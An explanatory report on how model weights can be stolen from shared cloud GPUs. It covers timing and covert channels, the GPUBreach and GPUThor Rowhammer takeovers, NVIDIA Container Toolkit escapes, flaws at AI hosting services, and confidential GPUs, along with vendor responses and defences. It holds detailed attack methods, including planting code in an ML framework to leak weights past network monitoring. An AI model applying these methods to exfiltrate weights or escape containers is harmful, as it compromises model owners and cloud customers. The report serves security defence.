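| Gu and colleagues | Effects of memory barriers | H100, H200 | 1,570 | Which of 20 language models; answer length |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Access counters | Grace Hopper | 8,500 | Which of ten small programs |
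| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Driver | Grace Hopper | 8,100 | Which of 20 language models; length of prompt and answer |

### Why these speeds are not leak rates

Copying the 8.3 MB adapter at 8,500 bits (about 1,060 bytes) per second would take 2.2 hours, and copying the 16 GB reference model would take 174 days. Over the TLB channel, the adapter would take 35 minutes and the model 47 days. But these channels need a cooperating sender in the victim's slice, so a thief would first have to get code into that slice.

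Zhang and colleagues suggest that the thief could hide such code in a machine-learning framework. Code there can already read the weights and could normally send them over the internet, so the thief needs the covert channel only if the owner blocks or monitors the server's network connection. If the owner relies on network monitoring to detect theft, the thief could use a tampered library to steal an adapter within hours without leaving a trace in the network logs.

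Without a sender, the spy learns which model ran and roughly how much text it processed. Spying for longer reveals the lengths of more answers but no weights, because a neural network's weights do not ordinarily affect when it launches tasks or which addresses it uses. Nazaraliyev and colleagues expect a refined attack could estimate the number of a victim's memory accesses to within 5%, but that count would not reveal the data itself.

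### NVIDIA's answer and the researchers' reply

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings about Grace Hopper but told the researchers that it does not consider them a security issue. It argued that the leak is coarse-grained and that customers who do not trust each other do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attacks do not require the attacker and victim to share an NVLink connection. They add that on machines with several Grace Hopper chips, customers can still delay each other through the driver.

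NVIDIA's first argument is sound for weight theft. None of the attacks recovered any weights, and running them for longer would not change that. They do not steal architectures either because, like the attack on time-slicing, they only recognise known models. The main risk is that a thief could learn which public model an owner fine-tuned, and then need to steal only the owner's adapter.

The second argument does not address the leaks, which come from shared counters and a shared driver. NVIDIA's conclusion is also too broad. The lengths of a company's answers may be confidential even if its weights are safe, and NVIDIA promises that one client cannot affect another's work.

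Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose giving each slice its own counters and share of the driver's time. Separate virtual GPUs might help if NVIDIA supported them on this chip, but the delays could reappear in the software that manages them. The researchers also cite MIGraine, a later attack that leaks information between slices through page faults, even when each slice is a separate virtual GPU.

These three studies did not test MIG on any of the chips that AWS, Google and Azure use for the fractional GPUs they rent out, and only Google's chip supports MIG. The attacks are more relevant to smaller providers and hosting companies that rent out slices of an A100 or H100, or put several customers' containers on one Grace Hopper machine. Bit-flip attacks on GPU memory are a separate danger because they can change data as well as measure how long it takes to access.

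### Whether a whole GPU each is enough

A customer with a whole GPU does not share its TLBs or L2 cache with other customers, but can still share connections outside the chip. Gu and colleagues describe *Spy in the GPU-box*, an attack on linked GPUs in which a program on one GPU monitored another's L2 cache. The program needed access to the victim's memory on the other GPU, and Google's G4 machines block such access between VMs.

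*NVBleed* (2025) showed that NVLink, which connects GPUs, can leak information between programs. Programs on linked GPUs slow each other's transfers, and ordinary users can read NVIDIA's performance counters for the link, which reveal other programs' traffic. Its covert channel carried 70,590 bits per second with a 4.78% error rate. The researchers tested their attacks on an NVIDIA server and on a Google Cloud machine with eight V100 GPUs.

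NVIDIA says that untrusted customers do not share NVLink, which would rule out such attacks between customers, but the cloud provider decides who gets which GPU. A customer who rents all the linked GPUs is safe from other customers on that link, but one who rents only some of the GPUs in a large linked group, such as Google's A4X Max, may not be.

Even GPUs without a direct link can leak information through the server's main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* traces the answer-length attack described earlier to the memory controller, which handles all requests to a section of main memory. When the victim's GPU writes to main memory, the server translates the GPU's addresses using page tables also stored there. These writes and lookups delay the spy's reads. The delay grew with the number of different memory pages the victim used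 and disappeared when the researchers turned off address translation.

The spy could sometimes also detect whether a model had refused a request, because refusals are often shorter than answers. Its accuracy, with refusals and answers weighted equally, reached as high as 95.5% on a small Qwen model. It could not distinguish refusals from answers on Mistral-7B, which answered most of the forbidden requests at full length.

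The correlation between estimated and true answer lengths was 0.99 when the researchers set the lengths themselves, but it fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model decided when to stop. The attack also failed on three of nine newly started victim programs, because the spy could not tell where one answer ended and the next began. The attack needed pauses of about two seconds between requests.

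The victims also kept part of their model or working data in main memory, so they wrote to it steadily. With artificial traffic, the researchers detected no leak when writes averaged less than about 2 GB per second. With real models, they could sometimes tell when a small model was generating text, even though it wrote only about 0.5 GB per second. A model that fits on its GPU would normally write little to main memory, so this attack is less of a threat to it. The researchers tested the attack across processes, containers and user accounts, but did not report testing it between VMs, which the large clouds use to separate customers.

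Main memory, used as a covert channel, carried 20 bits per second almost without error. At that speed, planted code would need 38 days to send the 8.3 MB adapter, but less than seven minutes to send a 1,000-byte access token for the model's storage.

Separating customers by memory controller almost eliminates the leak. On a server with two processors, the victim delayed the spy's reads by 336 nanoseconds when both used the same controller, but by only 0.3 nanoseconds when they used controllers on different processors. The provider has to arrange this separation, though a customer who rents the whole server does not need it.

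## Taking over a GPU's memory with bit flips: GPUBreach and GPUThor

The timing attacks on shared GPUs could identify a neighbour's model but recovered none of its weights. In 2026, a University of Toronto group used Rowhammer, the bit-flipping attack behind DeepSteal, to read about 16 GB of a neighbour's language-model weights from GPU memory in a minute and a half. This appears to be the closest any published attack by a co-resident process has come to copying a whole model, though it works only on certain GPUs with certain settings.

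The group had shown a year earlier that Rowhammer works on GPUs. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped eight bits in four banks, or sections, of memory on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card. One flip in the right place reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The model stored its weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, in which a few bits hold an exponent. Flipping the top bit of the exponent can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which overwhelms everything else the network computes. GPUHammer damaged models this way but did not read any data from them.

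### How one flipped bit opens the whole memory

NVIDIA's GPUs keep their page tables in the same memory as programs' data. A program isn't allowed to edit its page table, but the table is stored in ordinary memory cells, so Rowhammer can change it anyway. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used such a change to gain control of the table.

Each entry in the table gives the physical location of one page of the program's memory. Suppose an entry points to a location 100 MB from the start of GPU memory. In binary, the bit worth 16 MB in that number is 0. If it flips to 1, the entry points to 116 MB instead. The program still uses the same address, but it now reads and writes someone else's page, or another page of its own.

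One misdirected entry exposes only one page. The attacker therefore arranges for the entry to point to a page that holds another of the attacker's own page tables. The attacker's program can then edit that table like ordinary data, and the GPU's translation hardware, which is still working correctly, uses whatever physical addresses the program writes there. The program can write an address, read the memory at that location and repeat this until it has read the GPU's entire memory.

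The hard part was getting page tables next to memory rows that the attacker could hammer. NVIDIA's driver initially prevents this by keeping the tables away from programs' data. Lin and colleagues found that once the space set aside for tables is full, the driver puts new ones in the same pool as ordinary data. The attacker can tell when this happens from a short delay.

### The test on an RTX A6000

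The researchers used an A6000 with 48 GB of memory. They first searched six memory banks for weak cells, which took about three and a half hours per bank, and found 34 flips. Only nine were usable, because a flip has to change the location stored in an entry by at least 2 MB. An attacker would have to repeat the search on every new card, since each has different weak cells.

Once the researchers knew where a usable bit flip was, their program gained access to all of the GPU's memory in 17 seconds on average. The step that redirects the entry worked in 44% of attempts, so the program usually had to repeat it once or twice.

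Reading the entire memory took more than ten seconds. That was too slow for the researchers' first target, private keys that NVIDIA's encryption library cuPQC keeps in GPU memory for less than a millisecond. They had to narrow down which pages might hold a key and read those at the right moment, and they recovered the key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. A model's weights stay in GPU memory, so a thief would have time to read them.

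### Copying a language model's weights

In the weight-theft experiment, the victim was a long-running language-model server on the same GPU as the attacker's program. Lin and colleagues tested public models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters and about 16 GB of weights. Copying all of a model's weights took about 1.5 minutes.

The 16 GB reference model is the same size. Copying it would take 507 years at one byte per second, the speed of L1TF Reloaded, and about 58 years at DeepSteal's speed. If the 1.5 minutes covered only the model's weights, the leak rate was about 180 MB per second, and copying the 264 MB adapter at that rate would take about 1.5 seconds. DeepSteal had to keep hammering as it read. GPUBreach needs hammering only to get control of a page table, after which the attacker reads memory much as any program reads its own.

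The researchers used the copied weights only to identify which public family a model came from. They calculated the average, the spread and the share of zeros for each layer of the four original models, and compared these with the same figures from the copy. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, every fine-tuned version scored at least 0.97 against its family's original model. Mistral models also scored 0.94 against Llama 2, but they scored higher against the original Mistral model. The comparison took about 15 minutes.

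Lin and colleagues left rebuilding a working model from the copy to future research. For a fine-tuned version of a public model, this would probably take little work. A thief who has identified the model's family knows the size of every layer and can run the public version to learn how the serving software arranges the layers in memory, much as the researchers did to calculate their reference figures. A model with a secret architecture would be harder to reassemble, but the thief would have all of its weights and could take as long as needed.

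### From the GPU to the whole machine

An attacker with this access can change GPU memory as well as read it. In one test, the researchers altered a single instruction in the GPU's copy of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication library. The accuracy of five image-recognition networks, which had ranged from 57% to 80%, fell to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. The attack did not alter the weights, so an owner checking them for tampering would have found nothing wrong.

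A GPU's page tables can also point to the server's main memory, which gives the attacker a route to the rest of the machine. The usual defence is an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can access. The Hacker News (2026) reported on GPUBreach and two similar attacks by other groups, GDDRHammer and GeForge. GDDRHammer corrupts the GPU's page tables, while GeForge corrupts the directory that points to them, according to Tom's Hardware. Both can take over the whole machine, but only when the IOMMU is off, which is the default BIOS setting according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

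GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU access the part of main memory where the GPU and its driver exchange messages. NVIDIA's driver used much of the data there without checking it. The researchers forged a message that made the driver corrupt the operating system's kernel, which gave them full administrator rights.

With those rights, a thief can read the model's files, any storage token in main memory and the data of every other container under the same operating system, and so no longer needs to search GPU memory for weights. The researchers tested a physical machine and did not attack a hypervisor. In a rented virtual machine (VM) with its own GPU, the driver runs inside the VM, so the same attack would give control of that VM but not, by itself, of the physical server it runs on.

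### Which GPUs and which kinds of sharing are exposed

GPUBreach requires a GPU with GDDR6 memory that is vulnerable to Rowhammer and has error correction (ECC) turned off. The attacker must also run code on the victim's GPU, either by taking turns with the victim or through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers, which they do not name, that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Providers have a reason to leave it off, because on these cards ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. The most exposed model owners are therefore those whose hosting company runs several customers' containers on one of these cards with ECC off.

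The large clouds' fractional GPUs are less exposed. GPUBreach needs unified virtual memory, a feature that moves data automatically between main memory and the GPU. According to Lin and colleagues, this feature is unavailable when virtual GPUs take turns on one chip, which is how Azure, and apparently AWS, share GPUs between customers. The Toronto group also found no bit flips on the L4 and A10 chips that AWS and Azure divide, even with its later, stronger method. No one appears to have published a test of the RTX PRO 6000, which Google divides.

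It is unknown whether GPUBreach works with Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) slices. Each slice has its own memory controllers, which should prevent an attacker from hammering rows beside another slice's data. But GPUBreach corrupts the attacker's own page tables, which would be in the attacker's own slice. Other slices would then be protected only if the GPU blocks forged entries that point outside the attacker's slice. Lin and colleagues also list the attack's effect on confidential computing as unknown.

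Large data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use a different kind of memory called HBM. The GPUBreach researchers knew of no Rowhammer attack on GPUs with HBM, and there still appears to be no known attack as of December 2026. The Toronto group saw no bit flips on an A100 in 2025 or on an A30, another data-centre GPU with HBM, in 2026. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that NVIDIA found no bit flips on cards with HBM2e, a later version of HBM.

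These results do not prove that HBM is immune. A test can find flips only if its hammering method suits the memory, and the number found on the A6000 rose several thousandfold within about a year as methods improved. Researchers have studied Rowhammer in HBM2 chips in the laboratory. The H100's HBM3 has error correction inside the memory chip, which probably hides single flips but might not stop an attack that causes several at once.

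### GPUThor: thousands of times more flips

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC. This was good advice at the time, because the researchers had found only single flips, which ECC can repair. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defeated ECC by causing so many flips that some fell close together.

Attackers also access decoy rows to divert the memory's built-in defence against hammering. Earlier attacks on GPUs accessed the decoys about as often as the rows next to the target, which wasted many of their accesses. GPUThor concentrates on the rows next to the target and uses just enough decoys to divert the defence, which allowed it to hammer 6.6 times as intensely as GPUHammer.

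On the A6000, GPUThor caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, while the earlier attacks caused between 16 (GPUHammer) and 758 (GDDRHammer). The researchers tested four banks on each of four workstation cards with ECC off. The table also gives the number of times two or three flips fell within the same 16 bytes, and the total time needed to take over the GPU's page tables, including the search for a usable flip.

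| GPU | Flips per gigabyte | Two flips within 16 bytes | Three flips within 16 bytes | Takeover time with GPUHammer's method | Takeover time with GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,000 | 13 | 0 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 75,000 | 15 | 0 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 377,000 | 306 | 2 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A6000 | 114,000 | 53 | 0 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |

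GPUThor removes most of the preparation that GPUBreach needed. If a takeover takes 1.1 minutes and copying 16 GB takes another 1.5, a thief on an A6000 without ECC could steal the whole reference model in less than three minutes. GPUThor does not report doing both in one test, but it used GPUBreach's published code for the takeover, so the two steps should work together.

### Why error correction can fail

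To see the limits of a code that repairs one error and detects two, suppose the memory stores every bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. When it reads a damaged pattern, it restores whichever of the two differs from it in fewer bits.

| Flips in a stored 0000 | Pattern read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | The memory restores 0000, which is correct |
| Two | 0011 | Both patterns are equally close, so the memory reports an error it cannot repair |
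| Three | 0111 | The memory restores 1111, which is wrong, and reports a successful repair |

NVIDIA has not disclosed its error-correcting code, which uses far fewer check bits than this one for the same amount of data. Lin and colleagues infer from their tests that it adds one byte of check bits to every 16 bytes of data. It has the same weakness. When three bits flipped within one group on an A6000, the GPU's attempted repair flipped a fourth, and the GPU counted the event as a corrected error.

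When two bits in a group flip, the GPU detects the error and shuts down every program it is running, but the shutdown takes about 10 milliseconds. Until then, programs keep running and can use the damaged data. If the damage is in a page table, the attacker can use the forged entry during that time.

### Taking over a GPU with ECC on

The researchers then turned on ECC on their A6000 and hammered four banks. They caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not repair, and one that it silently "repaired" to a wrong value. The silent error and 26 of the others could redirect a page-table entry in a way useful to an attacker. The attacker has to find these flips without crashing the GPU, which took about four days. The takeover then took less than two minutes.

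Silent errors are more dangerous than detected ones because the attacker's program keeps running. The researchers used a silent error to gain administrator rights on the host even with the IOMMU on. With a detected error, they had to act before the shutdown, and they gained administrator rights in under one millisecond, but only with the IOMMU off.

The A6000 is the only card on which the researchers tested the takeover with ECC on, although The Next Web reports that it worked on all four. They had rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on. No other user shared the A6000 during this test. Their method depends on predicting where the driver will place data, which would be harder if a neighbour were also using memory. No one appears to have copied a neighbour's weights from a GPU with ECC on.

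An attacker who relied on a detected error would have little time to copy weights directly. At 180 MB per second, 10 milliseconds is enough for about 1.8 MB, less than a quarter of the 8.3 MB adapter. But an attacker with administrator rights would keep them after the crash. When the victim's server restarts, it normally loads the weights through main memory again, where the attacker can read them.

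Attackers can also use GPUThor to disrupt a service. On the A6000, it caused about one unrepairable error an hour, and each error stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset the GPU. The researchers estimate that such an attack could make a cloud GPU unavailable about 23% of the time. After each error, the GPU replaces the damaged row with a spare, but each bank has only eight spares. Within 18 hours, one bank on the A6000 had run out of spares, and the GPU had marked itself as defective.

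An administrator would notice repeated crashes like these. A thief who avoids them still raises the number of corrected errors, which NVIDIA's monitoring tool reports, but the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

### How NVIDIA and the cloud providers answered

The Toronto group told NVIDIA about GPUHammer in January 2025 and also told major cloud providers, including AWS, Google and Microsoft. That July, NVIDIA published a notice recommending ECC, as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports.

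The researchers disclosed GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025 and later to the three cloud providers. NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice. Google paid them $600, far less than its award for L1TF Reloaded. The payment may have been small because no one had shown GPUBreach on a GPU that Google shares between customers. AWS and Microsoft do not appear to have published a response.

NVIDIA learned of GPUThor on April 29, 2026, and issued a second notice on August 21, four days before the researchers published their paper. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for scientists, NVIDIA now recommends using ECC together with an IOMMU and says that ECC is not a complete defence by itself. A driver update alone does not fully solve the problem either. NVIDIA also advises administrators to monitor memory errors, review how users share GPUs and choose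 data-centre products where they need more assurance.

The researchers also disclosed GPUThor to AWS, Google, Microsoft and the provider whose cards had ECC off. AWS, Google and Microsoft do not appear to have answered publicly. The researchers have released GPUBreach's code and planned to release GPUThor's on November 15, 2026, so an attacker would not have to develop these methods from scratch.

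### Proposed repairs

NVIDIA could block the known route to a takeover by changing its driver so that page tables never end up in rows next to programs' data. An attacker could then no longer directly hammer the rows beside a table. On ordinary processors, researchers have found ways to hammer page tables indirectly, but Lin and colleagues expect this to be harder on GPUs because GPU memory responds more slowly. Separating the tables would not protect a model's weights from the kind of damage GPUHammer caused.

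The driver could also check every message from the GPU before using it. This would stop GPUBreach from spreading to the rest of the machine when the IOMMU is on, but the attack could still read GPU memory. Another option is to restrict the small memory pages that help the attacker position page tables. The attack would then need 16 to 256 times as much memory, more than most GPUs have. But some transfers between main memory and the GPU could take up to 256 times as long.

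Checking the integrity of page tables would be a stronger defence. The GPU would store a short authentication code with each entry, calculated from the entry and a secret key, and recalculate the code whenever it used the entry. An attacker who flips bits in the entry cannot work out the matching code without the key, so the GPU would reject the entry. Unlike ECC, this check doesn't depend on how many bits have flipped. Lin and colleagues say it would fully stop GPUBreach.

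Memory chips could also count how often programs access each row and refresh the neighbouring rows before any bits flip. On the four cards in the GPUThor study, the first flips appeared after roughly 12,000 to 16,000 accesses. Counting would protect weights as well as page tables, but GDDR6 would need a redesign to support it, so it can't help cards already in use. Tests of DDR5 have also shown that counting isn't certain to stop every flip. The overhead of such defences on GPUs is still largely unknown.

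A stronger error-correcting code would force attackers to flip more bits at once, but it would use more memory and reduce speed. Until better hardware arrives, a company that serves a model on one of the four vulnerable cards can ask its provider whether ECC and the IOMMU are on. It can also refuse to share the card with other customers, which prevents them from running the attack on it.

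## Escaping the container: NVIDIAScape and flaws in AI hosting services

GPUBreach and GPUThor could give an attacker administrator rights over a victim's machine, but only on certain GPUs and after a search for weak memory cells. A bug in ordinary software can give the same rights regardless of the hardware. In 2024 and 2025, the security company Wiz found two such bugs in the program that connects containers to NVIDIA GPUs. In early 2024, its researchers also uploaded their own models or code to three AI hosting services and from there could have accessed other customers' models or data.

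### Why GPU containers are easier to escape

Containers on one machine share its kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape from any of them. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reports on attack code that uses such a flaw to give a program in a container full control of the host. The code targeted Ubuntu 26.04, which had no patch yet.

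An attacker who takes over the kernel of a virtual machine (VM) still has to get past the hypervisor, but that boundary can fail too. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a Linux flaw that let a VM read its host's memory on the live service of Vercel, a web-hosting company. The flaw gave full control of the host only in laboratory tests.

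GPU support gives attackers another way to escape a container. A new container has no access to the GPU, so a program on the host has to attach the GPU and its driver files. This program is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which many AI platforms install in advance. The toolkit runs with administrator rights on the host and handles files supplied by the customer before some of the container's restrictions take effect. A flaw in the toolkit can therefore expose the host directly.

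Wiz's researchers first asked whether programs sharing a GPU could read each other's models through it. They put that work aside when they saw how many ways there were to attack the toolkit, which suggests they expected a software bug to be easier to exploit than the shared GPU.

### Two flaws in NVIDIA's toolkit

The first flaw, CVE-2024-0132, gave a malicious container access to the host's files. The toolkit checked that certain files were inside the container before attaching them, but the container could rearrange its files in between, so that the toolkit attached the host's whole file system instead. At first Wiz could only read the host's files this way, which would be enough to copy a model. Wiz then used a connection to the software that manages containers to start a new container with full rights over the host.

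Google's gVisor did not prevent the escape, because the toolkit's flawed code ran outside the container. On some systems with gVisor, an attacker might have had to adjust the last step to full control.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the second flaw, CVE-2025-23266. A container starts from an image, a package of files and settings chosen by whoever built it. While the container is starting, the toolkit runs a small program called a hook on the host with administrator rights. The hook accepted settings from the image, including one that can make a program load additional code. An attacker could put both the setting and the code in the image, and the host would run that code with administrator rights. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) also attributes the flaw to a lack of restrictions on these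 settings.

| | CVE-2024-0132 | CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) |
|---|---|---|
| What the toolkit trusted | File locations it had checked earlier | Settings in the container's image |
| First gain | Reading all the host's files | Full control of the host |
| Severity score | 9.0 out of 10 | 9.0 out of 10 |
| Toolkit versions affected | Up to 1.16.1 | Up to 1.17.7 |
| NVIDIA's announcement | September 26, 2024 | July 15, 2025 |
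| Repaired version | 1.16.2, then 1.17.4 | 1.17.8 |

The first flaw needed a second patch because NVIDIA's security team found that the original was incomplete. The flaw did not affect systems that attached GPUs through a newer method, the Container Device Interface, but in toolkit versions before 1.17.5 those were the only systems that NVIDIAScape affected.

NVIDIAScape also affected the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters. NVIDIA's entry in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) lists affected versions up to 25.3.0, while Wiz lists them up to 25.3.1. NVIDIA's figure is probably right, because Wiz offers a workaround only for versions before 25.3.1. In the MITRE record, the American cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation on July 18, 2025.

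After the 2024 flaw, AWS released patched system images for its container services. Customers had to move their machines to the new images (AWS, *Issue with NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2024-0132, CVE-2024-0133)*, 2024). After NVIDIAScape, AWS (2025) issued an updated toolkit for Amazon Linux. A company whose model runs on someone else's hosting service cannot install such a patch itself and has to rely on the host.

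*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes how Wiz tested the 2024 flaw on two live services. On DigitalOcean's Paperspace, the researchers escaped from their container to its host, where they found credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines. These credentials gave access to customers' models, source code and passwords. An attacker on such a service can start from any machine in the cluster and does not need to share one with a particular victim.

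### Hugging Face

A hosting service has to run what its customers upload, and a model file can contain code as well as weights. Many developers save models in pickle, a Python file format that can run code as soon as a program loads the file. Researchers at Wiz altered a copy of the public model GPT-2 to run their commands and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing and running models.

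The model ran in a container on Amazon's Kubernetes service. The container could request its host machine's credentials from an internal address meant for the machine itself. The researchers used these credentials to list the containers in the cluster and read stored secrets. Wiz's detailed report says that these secrets could have given access to other customers' models. A shorter summary by Wiz says that the researchers did gain access to other customers' models, applications and datasets.

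The researchers found a second weakness in Hugging Face Spaces, where customers host applications. Code that ran while Hugging Face was building an application could overwrite any container image in a store that many customers shared. An attacker could have used this to plant code in another customer's application and read any model the application loaded.

Wiz recommended that Hugging Face stop containers from requesting the machine's credentials and require a login for the image store. Hugging Face reported that it had resolved all the issues and tightened the separation between the areas where models run. It kept allowing pickle files because so many developers use them, but it scans them, labels the dangerous ones and promotes a safer format, Safetensors. Scanning alone would not have stopped Wiz, because the service still ran models that its scanner had flagged.

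### Replicate

Replicate, another hosting service, let customers upload whole containers. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a container that the researchers could not escape. But the container shared a network connection with a trusted helper program, which fetched customers' requests from a central queue. The traffic was unencrypted, so the researchers could read it and insert their own commands into a connection the helper had already opened with its password.

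The queue held requests from many customers. Wiz's researchers redirected a request from their own second account to avoid touching anyone else's data. They received the prompt and the model's answer, and could change the answer. An attacker could have redirected any customer's requests this way and sent queries to private models, but Wiz did not report copying any weights.

*Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, written for Replicate by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, explains that the company knew its internal traffic was unencrypted but thought network isolation gave it time to fix this, overlooking the shared connection. Replicate removed the containers' special network rights within 24 hours of speaking with Wiz, just over two weeks after the first report. It had encrypted all internal traffic from the model containers by February 20, 2024, and found no sign that anyone else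 had exploited the weakness.

These repairs protected the route to the queue, but many customers still shared the queue. Ben-Sasson and Riancho later used the toolkit flaw to escape to the host, where they found the password and again gained access to prompts and answers.

### SAP AI Core

SAP AI Core lets companies train and run models, so it has to run customers' code. Wiz's *SAPwned* reports that a proxy, a program that filters network traffic, at first blocked the researchers' container from SAP's internal network. SAP's checks stopped the container from running as administrator but let it run under the proxy's user identity, which was exempt from the filter.

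Inside the network, several services required no password. Six file stores held customers' code and training data, sorted by customer. A server for installing software let the researchers give themselves administrator rights over the whole cluster. With those rights, an attacker could have taken other customers' models and the credentials they had stored for accounts at AWS and elsewhere. To demonstrate the credential theft, the researchers retrieved the credentials of their own account.

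Wiz reported the flaws on January 25, 2024. SAP fixed the first in February and replaced the exposed credentials, but the researchers got around that fix within two weeks. SAP had fixed all the flaws by May 15, and Wiz says no customer data was compromised.

### Google's Vertex AI and a real intrusion

Vertex AI is Google Cloud's service for training and running models. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a flaw in Vertex AI that an attacker could begin exploiting without sharing hardware with the victim. If a customer uploaded a model without choosing a storage location, Google's software generated a predictable name for one. An attacker could claim that name first, and the software would send the model to the attacker's location because it checked that the location existed but not who owned it.

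The attacker then had a complete copy of the model. Unit 42 also used the flaw to run code on Google's servers, by swapping the uploaded model for a malicious one within about 2.5 seconds. When the victim deployed the model, the code obtained a credential with very broad rights. The credential gave access to the files of other models in the same Google-managed project, including one complete set of trained weights. Unit 42 did this in its own test environment, so the test does not show that the credential would have given access to another company's models.

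Unit 42 reported the flaw on March 5, 2026. Google added a random part to the storage name on March 31 and an ownership check on April 15. Customers have to update the software on their own computers to get these fixes.

Unit 42's earlier study, *ModeLeak*, warned that a malicious public model deployed on Vertex AI could copy out a company's other models and its fine-tuned adapters. Unit 42 also showed how an attacker could use an AI agent on Vertex AI to compromise a customer's wider cloud environment. Google responded by documenting more clearly which accounts and resources the service uses.

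All these cases were tests by researchers, but in December 2026 the South Korean provider NHN Cloud disclosed that real attackers had used flaws in NVIDIA's GPU drivers to breach containers and a hypervisor and install malware. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) reports that NHN found signs of outside communication involving some customers' machines but had not confirmed that personal data had leaked. There was no report of stolen models.

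NHN has not named the flaws. NVIDIA had announced 98 flaws in its GPU driver on September 30 and rated 63 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). Part of this driver runs in the kernel that all containers on a machine share.

### How this compares with side channels

An intruder who escapes the container can copy a model as an ordinary file. Copying the 16 GB reference model would take minutes, instead of the centuries needed with L1TF Reloaded. The copy is exact, so the thief doesn't have to guess or retrain any missing weights.

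Software flaws are also easier to fix than many timing leaks, which remain for as long as customers share the hardware. A new toolkit version fixed NVIDIAScape, and administrators who could not update immediately could disable the faulty hook. But a patch fixes only the flaw it was written for, and NVIDIAScape appeared in the same toolkit less than a year after an earlier flaw was patched.

### What the usual precautions would have stopped

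Wiz advises providers to assume that containers will fail and to put at least one stronger barrier, such as a VM, around each customer. An intruder who exploited either toolkit flaw would then have controlled only the VM they were already renting. This costs more because each VM needs its own GPU or a virtual share of one.

A VM would have helped less at Hugging Face and SAP, where the researchers requested credentials or contacted internal services over the network rather than breaking through the kernel. A program in a VM can do the same. At Replicate, a VM would have blocked the first attack only if the trusted helper had been outside it.

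Separate credentials limit how far an intruder can go after an escape. If each machine's credentials had given access only to the data of the customer using it, the researchers could not have moved from one DigitalOcean machine to the rest of the cluster or read other customers' secrets at Hugging Face. SAP would first have had to require credentials for its internal services. Replicate would have needed a separate queue, or separate access rights, for each customer.

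Limits on outgoing data can restrict which addresses a program may contact or how much it may send. At a limit of one megabyte per second, stealing the reference model would take hours, which gives the provider time to notice, but an intruder could still send out a small adapter or a password within seconds. The limit also has to be enforced outside the customer's machine, because an intruder with administrator rights on that machine could switch it off. SAP's filter failed because the customer's code could take on the filter's identity.

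A list of permitted addresses would not have been enough at Hugging Face either. For convenience, the researchers made their model return the results of their commands as ordinary answers, which the service had to let through. Capping the length of answers would slow this kind of theft. At 4 kilobytes per answer, a thief would need about 2,100 answers to extract the 8.3 MB adapter and four million to extract the reference model.

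## Confidential GPUs and CloakLM: encrypting and scrambling the model

An intruder who escapes a container and takes over its host can usually read every model on that host. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by running the model in a hardware-protected environment that the host's software cannot read. CloakLM, which Georgia Tech researchers published in June 2026, instead scatters a model's weights across GPU memory, so that a thief who copies the memory has trouble putting them back in order.

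### From an encrypted file to a running model

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the Blackwell generation that followed. The feature requires a confidential VM, whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never holds. Intel's version of this VM technology is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV.

Suppose a company stores only an encrypted copy of its weights in the cloud and leaves the key with a key service outside the rented machine. The model then starts in seven steps:

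1. The provider starts a confidential VM and gives it a whole GPU in confidential mode. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and it blocks the host from its protected memory.
2. The VM's driver and the GPU agree on secret keys for the traffic between them.
3. The processor and the GPU each produce a signed statement of what they are and what they are running. This is attestation.
4. The key service checks both statements. If they match what the company expects, it sends the key for the weights to the VM.
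5. The VM decrypts the weights in its own protected memory. It then encrypts them again with the traffic keys and puts them in a staging buffer, a piece of ordinary memory that the GPU can reach.
6. The GPU fetches the weights, decrypts them into its protected memory and runs the model.
7. When the VM shuts down, the GPU erases its memory and keys.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes NVIDIA's part of this process, in which programs can run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds. The company protecting its model must arrange the key service separately and decide which software to accept.

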